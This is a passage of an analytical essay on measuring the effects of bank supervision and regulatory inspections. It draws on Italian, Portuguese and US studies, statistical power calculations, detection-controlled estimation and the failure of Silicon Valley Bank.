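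The formula may favor banks with certain characteristics, so the selection is not random. Passalacqua and colleagues found that the inspected and uninspected banks were similar beforehand on most measures other than profitability, which they controlled for. Among the inspected banks, those with a higher rank did not have worse finances. But they had no ranks for the uninspected banks, so they could not test whether rank mattered across the cutoff between the two groups.

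Supervisors also added about seven banks by hand to each year's plan, sometimes after a whistleblower's tip. This is again selection on private information, though on a small scale. Seven banks out of 77 is 9%, so if their recorded bad loans would have risen by 20% without an inspection, including them would add about 1.8 percentage points to the estimated effect.

That would be a large part of the result. Bad loans rose by a little over 3% at inspected banks compared with uninspected ones, and total lending fell by about 2.5% before recovering after seven quarters. Passalacqua and colleagues also give larger figures, 12% for bad loans and 10% for lending, by adding up the effect over four quarters. But their outcome is total loans outstanding. If that total is 2.5% lower in each of four quarters, it is still only 2.5% lower at the end of the year, so adding up the quarters counts the same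 loans four times.

The most convincing check uses only the inspected banks, comparing those already visited that year with those still waiting. Inspectors reached about six banks a month, in an order that did not depend on the banks' health. The comparison shows a fall in lending of 1.2 to 2.0%, close to the main estimate, and a similar rise in bad loans. Since all of these banks were on the inspectors' list, the hand-picked ones could bias the result only if inspectors went to them unusually early or late.

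The finding that only troubled borrowers lost credit is a little harder to interpret. In the main analysis, a firm counts as troubled if an inspected bank reclassified its loan as bad within a quarter of the inspection. The inspection therefore affects which firms count as troubled, which is the bad-control problem again. The researchers also used definitions that do not depend on the inspectors, and these supported the finding.

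Spillovers could distort the lending estimate even if selection were random. Suppose an inspected bank cuts its loans by €10 million and borrowers then borrow half of that amount from an uninspected bank of the same size. The lending gap between the two banks grows by €15 million, but total lending falls by only €5 million.

### Portugal's largest banks

Passalacqua and colleagues left out Italy's largest banks, which now arrange the dates of their inspections with the European Central Bank. Portugal offers some evidence on large banks. After its government accepted international loans in 2011, supervisors ordered special inspections of the eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, studied the inspections of business loans in 2012 and 2013.

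Zombie firms could not survive without new credit from their banks. A bank may keep lending to one to avoid admitting that its earlier loans are lost. After an inspection, a bank was about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a reduction of about a fifth. Within a year, zombie firms whose bank had been inspected were one to two percentage points more likely to default.

Supervisors chose the banks by size rather than at random. They inspected only the eight largest, so there is no uninspected bank of similar size to compare them with. Bonfim and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from both inspected and uninspected banks. They measured how much inspected banks reduced lending to zombie firms relative to healthy ones, then subtracted the same difference at uninspected banks. A recession that hurts a firm affects its credit at every bank, and a bank short of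 money may lend less to everyone, so neither would bias this comparison.

The estimate could still be wrong if something else made large banks cut refinancing of zombie firms in particular at the same time. The 2012 inspection covered only construction, property and closely related businesses, and the inspected banks cut refinancing of zombie firms only in those sectors. A general change of policy at large banks is therefore an unlikely explanation, but pressure specific to property lending remains possible.

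In 2012, inspectors audited the loans of 2,856 firms. Within the banks, they picked a few large borrowers by hand but chose most of the firms at random. A researcher could therefore compare audited firms with others that had the same chance of selection at the same bank. But this comparison would measure only the additional effect of having an auditor open a particular file, because supervisors also used the sample to estimate losses on the whole portfolio, and the bank had to recognize those too.

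### What could be randomized at the largest banks

No agency seems to have used a lottery to decide how closely to supervise its largest banks. The law often forbids it by setting a minimum frequency for examinations, and a lottery could seem unfair to the losers. Inspections also take a lot of work. The Portuguese inspections took supervisors and outside auditors 153,000 hours, and the banks had to provide staff to answer their questions. The greatest objection is that if a large bank failed after a lottery had reduced its supervision, people who never agreed to the experiment would bear much of the losses.

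Even an agency willing to accept all this would have very few banks to work with. If it randomly assigned four of Portugal's eight banking groups to closer supervision, the two largest would be on the same side 43% of the time, and any difference between the sides might reflect size. Pairing banks of similar size and tossing a coin within each pair would fix that imbalance. But four coins can land in only 16 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value from a randomization test would be 1/16, or about 6%.

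Agencies could more easily randomize parts of supervision while keeping every bank under close watch. The simplest part to randomize is timing. Every bank would have, say, its property loans reviewed within two years, in an order set by lottery, much as in the Italian comparison of early and late inspections. The dates would have to stay secret. *Stressed Banks* found that banks sold risky securities after the European Central Bank announced a review of their assets, and bought risky securities again after it ended.

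A timing lottery can measure effects only until the last bank has its review, so it suits short-lived effects better than lasting ones. This matters because European supervisors use two kinds of review whose effects differ in how long they last. Demartis (2026) studied commercial property lending at large eurozone banks from 2020 to 2024. After on-site inspections, banks set aside more money against bad loans and continued to do so, whereas the effect of narrower remote reviews soon faded. The study had no lottery, so selection on risk could affect the comparison.

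Supervisors could also randomize which topics they review, as could evaluators inside AI companies. If eight banks had ten loan portfolios each and supervisors randomly chose four at each bank for close review, researchers would have 80 portfolios to study instead of eight banks. They could compare reviewed and unreviewed portfolios within the same bank, which would remove differences between banks in size and management. If a review made a bank more careful everywhere, the comparison would miss that benefit. If the bank moved its risky lending into the unreviewed portfolios, the comparison would make the review look more effective than it was. The Portuguese results are encouraging because banks changed their lending only in the sectors under inspection.

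Agencies could also choose a bank's team at random from the staff qualified to supervise it, which would be closer to a true lottery than the rotation of lead examiners. This would show how much examiners' strictness or experience matters at the largest banks, but not the effect of having a team at all.

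## Which outcomes show that oversight worked, when inspectors help produce the figures?

A lottery can make inspected and uninspected firms alike, but it cannot make their records alike, because inspectors help to produce the records. An inspection may leave a firm with fewer faults, and it also raises the chance that somebody writes a fault down:

recorded faults = true faults × share detected.

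Suppose a group of factories has 100 faults and the usual checks find 30% of them, so the record shows 30. After the regulator starts inspecting more closely, the factories have only 70 faults, but inspectors find 60% of them, so the record shows 42. Recorded faults have risen by 40% even though true faults have fallen by 30%. When the detection rate doubles, recorded faults fall only if true faults fall by more than half.

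A small randomized experiment in Norway found that on-site audits both uncovered and prevented violations. Telle, in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports that these audits detected more violations than firms' audits of themselves. Because firms were assigned at random, worse behavior is unlikely to explain the gap, and Telle takes it as evidence that firms hide violations. On-site audits also made firms comply substantially better afterwards, an effect that would not appear in a count of violations found during the audits.

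Inspections can also change what firms report about themselves. Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws*, argues that firms report their own violations to show regulators that they are willing to cooperate, and finds that they do so more after an inspection has found violations. Self-reported figures are therefore not an independent check on an inspector's work.

### What examiners do to a bank's accounts

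US banks publish quarterly accounts and sometimes revise them. Correia and colleagues compared the original and revised figures from 2007 onward. Banks were much more likely to revise their profits or equity in the month of an examination and just after it, and the rate returned to normal about six months later. In the quarter after an examination, 30% of banks within a year of failure revised their equity downward and 3% revised it upward. Among banks that survived, 3% revised it downward and 1% upward.

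Among banks whose state and federal examiners alternate, revisions were more common after federal examinations. Since the schedule decides whose turn it is, the examiners must have caused at least some of the revisions. The timing of the revisions alone would not show this, because banks may save up their paperwork until the examiners have gone. Correia and colleagues cannot tell how many of the losses reported in these revisions would have been reported later anyway.

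At failing banks, equity fell by about 9% of assets over the last five years, and about 4 points of that fall followed revisions. When a bank's tangible equity drops below 2% of its assets, its supervisor refers it to the FDIC, which prepares to close or sell it. Some banks first reported a figure just above 2% and fell below that threshold after revising it.

A researcher who uses reported capital as the outcome will therefore tend to find that closer supervision weakens banks. The share of bad loans is harder to interpret, because examiners can push it either way. It rises if they make a bank reclassify a doubtful loan as bad, and falls if they make the bank write the loan off, since a written-off loan leaves the books. In their final year, failing banks revised their bad loans downward slightly more often than upward. Faster write-offs might explain part of the lower share of bad loans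 at the top-ranked companies in each Federal Reserve district, but they would not explain those companies' steadier earnings.

### Strict examiners in the 2008 crisis

To estimate the effect of strictness on troubled banks, Correia and colleagues used the rotation between state and federal examiners as an instrument. If a bank's last four examinations before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 had alternated between the two, and state examiners had led the latest one, the bank was due for a stricter federal examination soon afterwards. The study counts a bank as strictly supervised if federal examiners led at least one examination there in the 18 months after Lehman's failure.

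The sample contains about 3,600 state-chartered banks, all eligible for rotation, with less than $10 billion in assets and more than five years in business. At the end of 2007, the banks due for a federal examination did not differ significantly from those due for a state one on any of the nine characteristics compared. Both groups had an average rating of 1.58 and bad loans of 1.2%, and their equity was 11.0% and 11.1% of assets.

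Because the agencies take turns, most of the other banks could expect a federal examination later. The treatment therefore consists largely of getting the stricter examiner earlier, just as losses were mounting. The early difference lasted because examiners were short of time and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. By the end of 2013, strictly supervised banks had received, on average, half an examination more than the others, and the gap in ratings did not close until 2014.

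| Outcome, late 2008 to 2013 | Average | Effect of strict supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating (1 is best) | 2.05 | +0.22 |
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
| Reported profit, share of assets | 0.47% | −0.29 points |
| Reported equity, share of assets | 9.1% | −0.3 points |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
| Chance of paying no dividend | 11% | +3.2 points |
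| Growth in loans | 14% | −5.8 points |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Insurance fund's cost, share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | −9.2 points |

Most of these figures make strict supervision look harmful. Correia and colleagues argue that the strictly supervised banks were really better capitalized, because they paid out less in dividends and their lower reported equity reflected losses that other banks were still hiding. This is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because that would require the true value of the loans, which the accounts misstated.

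The study estimates that dividends fell by 1.4% of a bank's pre-crisis assets, which is probably too high. By the same calculation, the average bank paid out 11% of its assets in dividends in just over five years, more than its total equity. Banks report dividends as a running total for the calendar year, so adding up the quarterly figures would count a January payment four times. If the study made this mistake and banks paid evenly through the year, the true cut was about 0.6% of assets. The finding that stricter supervision reduced dividends looks more reliable, because more of the strictly supervised banks paid none.

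The fall in lending was temporary, and by the end of 2018 there was no clear difference in total loans. Both comparisons seem to leave out banks that had disappeared by then. Because strictness affects which banks disappear, the comparisons may miss some of the lost lending.

### Why a strict supervisor closes more banks

In modern American banking, failure is usually a supervisor's decision, so the finding that strict supervision roughly doubled the chance of failure relative to the sample average is not necessarily evidence against supervision. Because its deposits are insured, a bad bank can stay open until an official closes it. Of the 557 commercial banks that have failed since 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day for closing a bank. Between 1865 and 1935, when federal deposit insurance barely existed, failures were spread about equally across weekdays.

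The Friday pattern shows that supervisors choose the day a bank closes, but not that they choose whether it closes. Silicon Valley Bank also failed on a Friday, after its depositors had started a run. The rotation of examiners is better evidence that supervisors affect whether a bank closes, because similar banks entered the crisis with different examiners due, and those assigned stricter ones were more likely to close.

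Leaving aside closures of solvent banks, the chance of failure is the product of two others:

P(failure) = P(insolvency) × P(closure, if insolvent).

Good supervision should make banks less likely to become insolvent and insolvent banks more likely to be closed. Suppose that a property crash leaves 60 of every 1,000 banks insolvent. A lenient supervisor closes 18 of them and a strict one closes 50. Judged by closures, the strict supervisor's record looks nearly three times as bad, even though both had the same number of insolvent banks. The other 42 insolvent banks under the lenient supervisor are still taking insured deposits and may be making risky investments with them.

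More failures could also mean that strict supervisors closed banks that would have recovered. Correia and colleagues say they cannot judge whether supervisors closed too many banks or too few. The insurance fund's losses are some evidence, because a healthy bank sold at a fair price should cost the fund almost nothing. Only 2% of failures between 2008 and 2023 cost it nothing, and the average cost was 23% of the bank's assets. But two to three times as many bidders competed for a failed bank in 2012–14 as in 2009–11, so even a fairly sound bank might have sold at a loss early in the crisis.

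If strict examiners mainly exposed hidden losses, the effect should be larger where house prices had fallen most. It was 4.3 percentage points among the more exposed half of banks and 2.1 among the rest. Correia and colleagues take this as support for that explanation, but the difference is within statistical error. Relative to each group's average failure rate (5.7% and 1.7%), the effect was larger at the less exposed banks.

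### Did strictness save the insurance fund money?

The main benefit that Correia and colleagues claim for strict supervision is that each failure costs less, but this is also their least secure result. The estimate is based on 116 failed banks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 18.8% of assets to an extra cost of 0.4%. The instrument is also much weaker for these banks. Its F-statistic, which measures how well an instrument predicts the treatment, is 16, compared with over 6,600 for the whole sample, probably because federal examiners went to most failing banks regardless of the schedule.

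The rotation makes the two groups of banks comparable at the start of the crisis, but strictness then changes which of them fail, so the two groups of failures are not alike. This is the main problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. If half of the banks had strict supervision, the study's estimates imply about 50 failures per 1,000 strictly supervised banks and 18 per 1,000 others. The 32 extra failures are probably less hopeless cases than the other 18, since a lenient supervisor would have let those banks carry on.

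| | Lenient supervision | Strict supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures per 1,000 banks | 18 | 50 |
| Average cost, share of the failed bank's assets | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Total cost (1 = the assets of one bank) | 5.2 | 9.8 |

If the 32 extra failures cost 14.4% of assets each and the other 18 cost 28.8% under either kind of supervisor, the average under strict supervision is 19.6%. The whole saving would come from adding cheaper failures to the average, and strictness would not have saved money at any individual bank.

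More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that, if the banks are of similar size, the insurance fund paid nearly twice as much in total under strict supervision, even though it paid less per failure. The total is higher however the sample divides between the two groups. This doesn't prove that strictness wasted money, because some insolvent banks that survived under lenient supervision may have failed after 2013, at a higher cost. A better test would compare all 3,600 banks over a longer period, counting the cost at surviving banks as zero. This would avoid comparing unlike failures, but the study gives costs only for banks that failed.

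Correia and colleagues list the closure of healthier banks as one of four explanations for the lower cost. The others are that strictly supervised banks had kept more capital, that better accounts made them easier to sell, and that early closure left less time for gambling. Strictly supervised banks failed 432 days sooner on average, and they attribute about 3.2 points of the 9.2-point saving to the earlier timing.

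The paper's own estimates do not support the claim that speed saved money. In the regression behind the 3.2 points, each extra day before failure goes with a *lower* cost, which implies that closing a bank 432 days sooner would raise the cost by 3.2 points. If speed explained part of the saving from strictness, the estimated saving should shrink once the regression controls for the time to failure, but it grows from 9.2 to about 12 points. These estimates do not show that early closure is expensive, because the banks with the worst losses probably failed first, when there were few bidders.

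### Why other studies find the opposite

Losing supervisors led to more failures in the Dallas study, whereas stricter supervision led to more failures in the 2008 crisis. The two studies cover different stages of a bank's decline. The Dallas thrifts lost their supervisors before they made their additional risky investments, but the banks in the later study had made most of their troubled loans before Lehman failed. An examiner who arrived in 2009 could not undo those loans, only affect, for the most part, how soon the losses came out and what happened next.

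Both effects can occur at once. Suppose strict supervision during the boom reduces the number of banks insolvent after the crash from 60 to 40 per 1,000, and strict supervisors then close 33 of those 40. Failures are still well above the 18 under lenient supervision, even though strict supervision prevented a third of the insolvencies. Whether a study finds more failures or fewer can depend on when oversight changed and how long the researchers kept counting.

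Eisenbach and colleagues find that extra supervisory hours reduce failures within a year. This result is harder to fit into this account because their data include the crisis. More hours may help a bank fix its problems, whereas a stricter examiner mostly exposes them. No study here measures both prevention and closure at the same banks.

### Estimating the faults that inspectors miss

Nuclear regulators' records have a similar problem. In 1993 an anti-nuclear group compared the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public reports with secret ones by an industry inspectorate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the commission's reports noted fewer than half of the shortcomings that the industry's inspectors had found, although the commission's inspectors had access to those findings. Claims Journal's *Uneven Enforcement Suspected at Nuclear Plants*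 reported that recorded violations also varied sharply between regions, which a congressional study described as a sign of inconsistent enforcement. Differences between the plants could also produce this variation.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate violations from detection using more than 1,000 of the commission's inspections. The approach is known as detection-controlled estimation, after the title of a later article, Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). In its simplest form it has two equations:

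P(violation) = F(plant's characteristics)

P(detection, if there is a violation) = G(inspector's characteristics).

The data show only whether an inspector recorded a violation. The probability of that is F × G, where F is the probability that a plant violates and G is the probability that the inspector detects a violation if there is one. A clean report has probability 1 − F × G and may mean that the plant complied or that the inspector missed a violation. The researcher chooses the F and G that make the observed reports most likely.

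The equations for violations and detection can be estimated separately only if some characteristics affect violations but not detection, and others affect detection but not violations. Suppose that one inspector records violations on 40% of visits and another on 20%, at plants that are equally likely to break the rules. The first inspector must be twice as good at detecting violations, but the reports would be the same whether 40% of the plants had violations and the first inspector caught them all, or 80% did and the first inspector caught half.

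Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applies a version of the method to tax audits and acknowledges this weakness. Examiners' relative skill is easier to estimate than the absolute level of detection, which depends on the mathematical form the researcher assumes for each equation. In effect, the model compares the other examiners with the best ones in the data. Their estimated detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. Feinstein suggests giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to establish the absolute level. The backchecks of pollution audits in Gujarat served a similar purpose.

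The basic model also assumes that examiners never record a violation that isn't there. This is riskier in banking, where a recorded loss on a loan may be one examiner's opinion. A further assumption is that hidden reasons for breaking the rules are unrelated to hidden reasons for getting caught, though Feinstein shows how to relax it. Selection on risk can also bias the results. If an agency sends its best inspectors to plants it privately suspects, the model will overstate their skill at detection, because some of the extra violations they find are due to the plants.

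The results for taxes are encouraging overall. The average examiner found about half of all evasion. Feinstein estimated that people who filed returns for 1982 evaded $47 billion in total, close to the tax authority's own figure of $46.2 billion, which was based partly on re-examining returns with extra information. But when Feinstein modeled overstated deductions separately, examiners seemed to detect them slightly less often than hidden income, even though deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein calls the detection estimates "somewhat troubling", and they are a good reason not to rely on the absolute levels.

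A researcher could measure the effect of oversight by including past inspections in the violation equation. That equation would then estimate prevention, while the detection equation accounted for differences in detection. The method needs inspectors who move between firms, because a researcher can't separate a plant's record from the habits of an inspector who has only worked there. Bank examiners rotate, so the method might suit banking better than an industry with resident inspectors.

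### Which figures supervisors control least

Supervisors control ratings more completely than any other outcome. Given one bank that will fail within a year and one that won't, a model based on ratings and the banks' ages picks out the failing bank about 96% of the time, according to Correia and colleagues. Part of this accuracy comes from officials predicting their own decisions, since a rating of 5 often leads to closure. For failures four to five years away, the figure drops to 66%, compared with 78% for a model based on public accounts. Few banks had bad ratings during the credit boom of 2000–07. Correia and colleagues call ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". Using them to judge a recent change in supervision would mostly measure what supervisors had noticed so far.

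The table ranks common outcomes from the most to the least under a supervisor's control.

| Outcome | Supervisor's control over the figure | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, findings and enforcement actions | Supervisors produce them | Closer inspection finds more problems |
| Bank failures | Supervisors usually decide when to close a bank | Strict supervisors close more insolvent banks |
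| Reported capital, profits and bad loans | Supervisors can make a bank revise them | Honest accounts look worse than flattering ones |
| Insurance fund's cost per failure | Bidders set the price, but supervisors influence which banks they bid for, and when | Strictness changes the mix of failed banks |
| Dividends and new lending | Supervisors can change what banks do, but not easily how they record it | Neither one measures safety |
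| Compensation claims, independently measured emissions and unplanned reactor shutdowns | Very little | The events may be rare, or firms may report them themselves |

The ranking also applies outside banking. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2006 testimony by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the commission judges plants by its inspectors' findings and by figures the plants report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. An inspector cannot create a shutdown by looking harder, so shutdowns are a better test than findings of whether inspections work. But an operator who knows the regulator is counting shutdowns may hesitate to shut down a reactor that should be shut down.

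Banking has no obvious equivalent of a compensation claim. One candidate is the later bankruptcy of firms that borrowed from a bank after an examination, because courts record bankruptcies and examiners cannot revise them. But a strict examiner may still push a weak borrower into bankruptcy by making the bank cut off its credit. Counting only new borrowers would avoid most of that problem and come closer to showing whether the bank had begun to lend more carefully.

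## How much data would it take to detect fewer failures?

Governments mainly want bank supervisors to prevent failures, so the natural test of their work is to count failures. But most banks survive most years, whoever supervises them. Even if supervisors had no control over when a bank closes, a study would need data on a great many banks or years to tell a real effect from luck.

### The basic calculation

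A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, so they accept a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect and a one-in-twenty chance of finding one that isn't there. Suppose an agency uses a lottery to pick banks for closer supervision. If p₀ is the yearly failure rate among the other banks and p₁ is the rate among the chosen ones, each group needs roughly

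n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

bank-years, where a bank-year is one bank observed for one year. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

If 0.5% of banks fail each year and closer supervision halves that rate, n is about 9,400. An agency with 770 companies, about as many as Eisenbach and colleagues studied, would need 24 years of data if it split them into two equal groups. The United States has only eight banks that count as systemically important worldwide, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Two groups of four would need more than 2,300 years of data.

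| Effect of closer supervision on the yearly rate | Bank-years needed per group | Years needed with eight banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure falls from 0.5% to 0.05% | 2,100 | 530 |
| Failure falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | 9,400 | 2,300 |
| Failure falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,000 | 17,600 |
| Severe stress falls from 5.3% to 2.65% | 850 | 210 |

The number of failures matters most. In the second row, one group would have about 47 failures on average and the other 23. The study of strict examiners in the 2008 crisis could detect an effect because more than 100 of its 3,600 banks failed.

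These figures also assume that every chosen bank gets closer supervision and no other bank does. In OSHA's lottery, being chosen raised a workplace's chance of an inspection by only 56 percentage points. If being chosen raised a bank's chance of closer supervision by the same amount, the study in the second row would need about three times as many bank-years.

### Fifteen years without a failure

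Suppose an agency watches eight firms closely for 15 years and none of them fails. That is 120 firm-years with a perfect record. If the true yearly risk were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)¹²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p ≈ 3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because with no failures in n firm-years the upper limit is about 3/n. At a yearly risk of 2.5%, five times the rate in the earlier example, each firm has nearly a one-in-three chance of failing within 15 years. To rule out a yearly risk above 0.5%, all eight firms would have to survive for 75 years. Even then, the record would show only that failures were rare, and they might have been just as rare without supervisors.

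### Why the number of crises matters

Both calculations treat each bank-year as an independent trial, but bank failures cluster in time. According to Tarullo, the four largest in US history were Washington Mutual in 2008 and First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature in the spring of 2023. The three failures in 2023 were not independent, because when Silicon Valley Bank failed, depositors and investors became nervous about banks that resembled it.

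A record with no failures is even less informative when failures cluster. In an extreme case, banks fail only in crises, and the eight firms either all survive or all fail. If the 15 years included one crisis, the record contains one independent observation rather than 120, and surviving one crisis is compatible with a 95% chance of failing in the next.

A lottery does better, because both groups go through the same crisis and the crisis provides failures to count. But the result describes the effect of supervision in that crisis, which may differ from its effect in the next. In simplified form,

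variance of the estimated average effect = v²/C + w²/N.

Here v measures how much the true effect varies between crises, C is the number of crises, w is the noise from individual banks, and N is the number of bank-years. Adding banks shrinks only the second term.

Suppose closer supervision prevents 80% of failures in a property crash but only 20% in a depositor panic, and the two kinds of crisis are equally common. The average effect is 50%, but a researcher with data from only one crisis will find an effect near 80% or 20%, however many banks the data include. Estimating the average to within about 20 points would take nine crises, or 180 years at one crisis every 20 years.

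### Rescues that hide failures

Some of the failures that would have been most informative never entered the records. In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks, including the largest. Tarullo thinks several very large banks might well have failed without that capital.

Rescues can make supervision look better than it is, because the largest banks get both the closest supervision and the most help. Suppose that in a crisis 4% of very large banks get into fatal trouble and the government rescues three-quarters of them, while 2% of medium-sized banks get into fatal trouble and receive no help. The recorded failure rates will be 1% and 2%. A researcher might credit embedded supervisors with halving the risk of failure, even though the very large banks were twice as likely to get into fatal trouble.

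Counting every rescued bank as a failure would overstate the number of failures, since many of the hundreds that took the Treasury's money would probably have survived without it. Using the insurance fund's losses would miss important cases. The failure of Washington Mutual, the largest of all, cost the fund nothing because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank cheaply and took on all its deposits.

### Risks that take years to show

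Tarullo points out that a badly made loan may perform well until a recession or a property crash. A supervisor who restrains a bank in 2004 may therefore prevent a failure in 2009, but a study that ends in 2006 will record only the lost lending.

Short studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose two banks each have $100 million of loans, 3% of them bad. One bank's supervisor stops it from expanding. The other bank carelessly lends a further $100 million, and 8% of the new loans will go bad after four years. Until then, the second bank's share of bad loans is 1.5%, because the new loans have doubled the total without adding any bad ones. In a two-year study, supervision would appear to have doubled the share of bad loans. By the fifth year, the second bank's share is 5.5%, and the same comparison shows that supervision nearly halved the share of bad loans.

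In a short study, an earlier failure can also look like an additional one. Strictly supervised banks failed sooner in the 2008 crisis, so a count that stopped in 2010 would have overstated the number of failures caused by strictness, because some of those banks would have failed later anyway.

Researchers can follow banks for longer, but over a decade the rules change, banks merge and examiners leave, which makes it harder to tell which oversight caused which outcomes. A study long enough to cover a whole boom and crash also includes only one of each, despite having several years of data.

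### When a proxy can stand in for failure

Because failures are rare, researchers mostly study proxies. In the study of district rank, for example, only one top-ranked company failed, so the evidence comes mainly from bad loans and earnings volatility. As the table above shows, detecting a halving of severe stress, one such proxy, takes about a tenth as much data as detecting a halving of failures.

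Whether this is legitimate depends on how oversight affects failure. In a simple linear model,

effect on failure = (effect on proxy × effect of proxy on failure) + effect through other routes.

A study of bad loans estimates only oversight's effect on this proxy. To draw a conclusion about failure, the researcher also needs to know how strongly bad loans contribute to failure, and must assume that the last term is zero, meaning that oversight affects failure only through bad loans.

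Suppose a supervisor presses a bank to cut risky property loans. The bank's share of bad loans falls by one percentage point, which lowers its yearly chance of failure by 0.2 percentage points. But the bank puts the money into long-term bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose, and this adds 0.3 points. The proxy has improved, although the bank's chance of failure has risen by 0.1 points. The error can also go the other way. If a supervisor makes a bank arrange emergency borrowing in case its depositors leave, the bank becomes safer but its share of bad loans does not change.

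A proxy can predict failure well and still violate the condition. Doctors learned this from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, and the drugs in the trial suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. In banking, writing off bad loans lowers the ratio of bad loans to total loans without making the bank safer.

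The Dallas study relied on a version of this condition when it estimated extra failures from the thrifts' additional risky investments. The estimate is complete only if losing supervisors affected failure solely through those investments.

Steady earnings can be misleading because some risks bring in regular income until they cause a very large loss. Before 2008, specialized insurers guaranteed mortgage securities for a fee. Tarullo notes that some had little other business and could not honor the guarantees when the housing market collapsed. For years, a study of earnings volatility would probably have rated such a firm as safe.

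Distance to default is more sophisticated. It measures how far a bank's assets would have to fall before they no longer covered its debts:

(value of assets − debts) ÷ standard deviation of the assets' value.

If the assets are worth 100, the debts are 92 and the standard deviation over a year is 4, the distance is 2. If changes are normally distributed, that implies a 2.3% chance of insolvency at the end of the year. If markets become calmer and the standard deviation falls to 2, the distance rises to 4 and the implied chance drops to about 1 in 30,000, even though the bank's assets and debts are the same. Researchers usually estimate the measure from share prices, so it tends to look best late in a boom, and an expected government rescue can improve it further.

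Checking whether a proxy captures the whole effect requires measuring the effect on failure directly, so the researcher would have to wait for about as many failures as without the proxy. Using several proxies with different weaknesses helps, but most of them can still miss the same risk, as happened at one bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the sixteenth-largest US bank at the end of 2022. Its main weaknesses were exposure to rising interest rates, a concentrated group of depositors with large uninsured balances, and poor preparation for sudden demands for cash, according to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026). A bank's share of bad loans would not reflect any of these weaknesses. SVB's reported earnings also excluded most of the loss on its bonds, because it had not sold them.

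SVB's distance to default would have depended on which prices a researcher used, because its equity was positive in its accounts but negative at market prices. The bank's auditor, KPMG, did not resolve this difference for outsiders. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) found that KPMG did not acknowledge at least six factors it knew could threaten SVB's survival.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, compared with around 10 at other banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Supervisors were planning to downgrade its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank failed first. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve later counted 54 matters that supervisors had raised before the failure, presumably including some they had already closed. None of the 54 required SVB to change its bond holdings. Many concerned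 procedures, such as how the bank measured interest rate risk. The Federal Reserve's list of open issues includes software development, outside suppliers and compliance with sanctions.

A researcher who counted findings would have ranked SVB among the most actively supervised banks of its kind, but would have found no orders to reduce its main risk. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of the treatment as well as of the outcome.

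### What one failure can show

Investigators have blamed SVB's failure on several causes. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the bank's managers had failed to control its risks, and that supervisors had underestimated its problems and done too little about those they found. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

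A 2026 review by the consulting firm Starling blamed SVB's failure on a culture of risk aversion and unclear responsibility for decisions among supervisors, rather than on deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators dispute the review's independence. They note that several government reviews named the 2019 loosening of rules as a key cause, and that Starling has ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed the loosening. The final report is due in early 2027, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026).

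More interviews may establish who knew what, but not how much each cause mattered, because one bank had weak managers, looser rules and slow supervisors all at the same time. According to the 2023 review, as quoted in Reg Report, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

It is also unclear when an order to reduce the bond holdings would have saved SVB. In late 2022, selling the bonds would have made hidden losses public and might have started the run sooner. An order in 2020 or 2021 would have cost much less, but the danger was harder to see then.

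The SVB case is still good evidence of a specific lapse, because the records show that supervisors identified serious weaknesses and did not make the bank fix them in time. It is weak evidence about supervision in general. Suppose each bank has a 0.25% chance of failing in a year under a good supervisor and a 0.5% chance under a poor one. If a researcher had picked one bank in advance and it failed that year, the odds that its supervisor was poor would double.

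But investigators picked SVB because it failed. If failures are independent, an agency with 100 banks has a 92% chance of at least one failure in a decade under good supervisors and a 99% chance under poor ones. Learning that some bank failed therefore barely changes the odds that the supervisors were poor. Tarullo warns against reading too much into such cases, and says the purpose of supervision is so vague that critics can blame almost any failure partly on supervisors.

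### Judging supervisors by results

Eisenbach and colleagues' model of how supervisors divide their time, first circulated in 2016, helps explain why results are a poor guide to supervisors' performance. Hours are limited and luck plays a part, so even supervisors who divide their time as well as possible will see some banks fail, while careless supervisors may see none fail for years.

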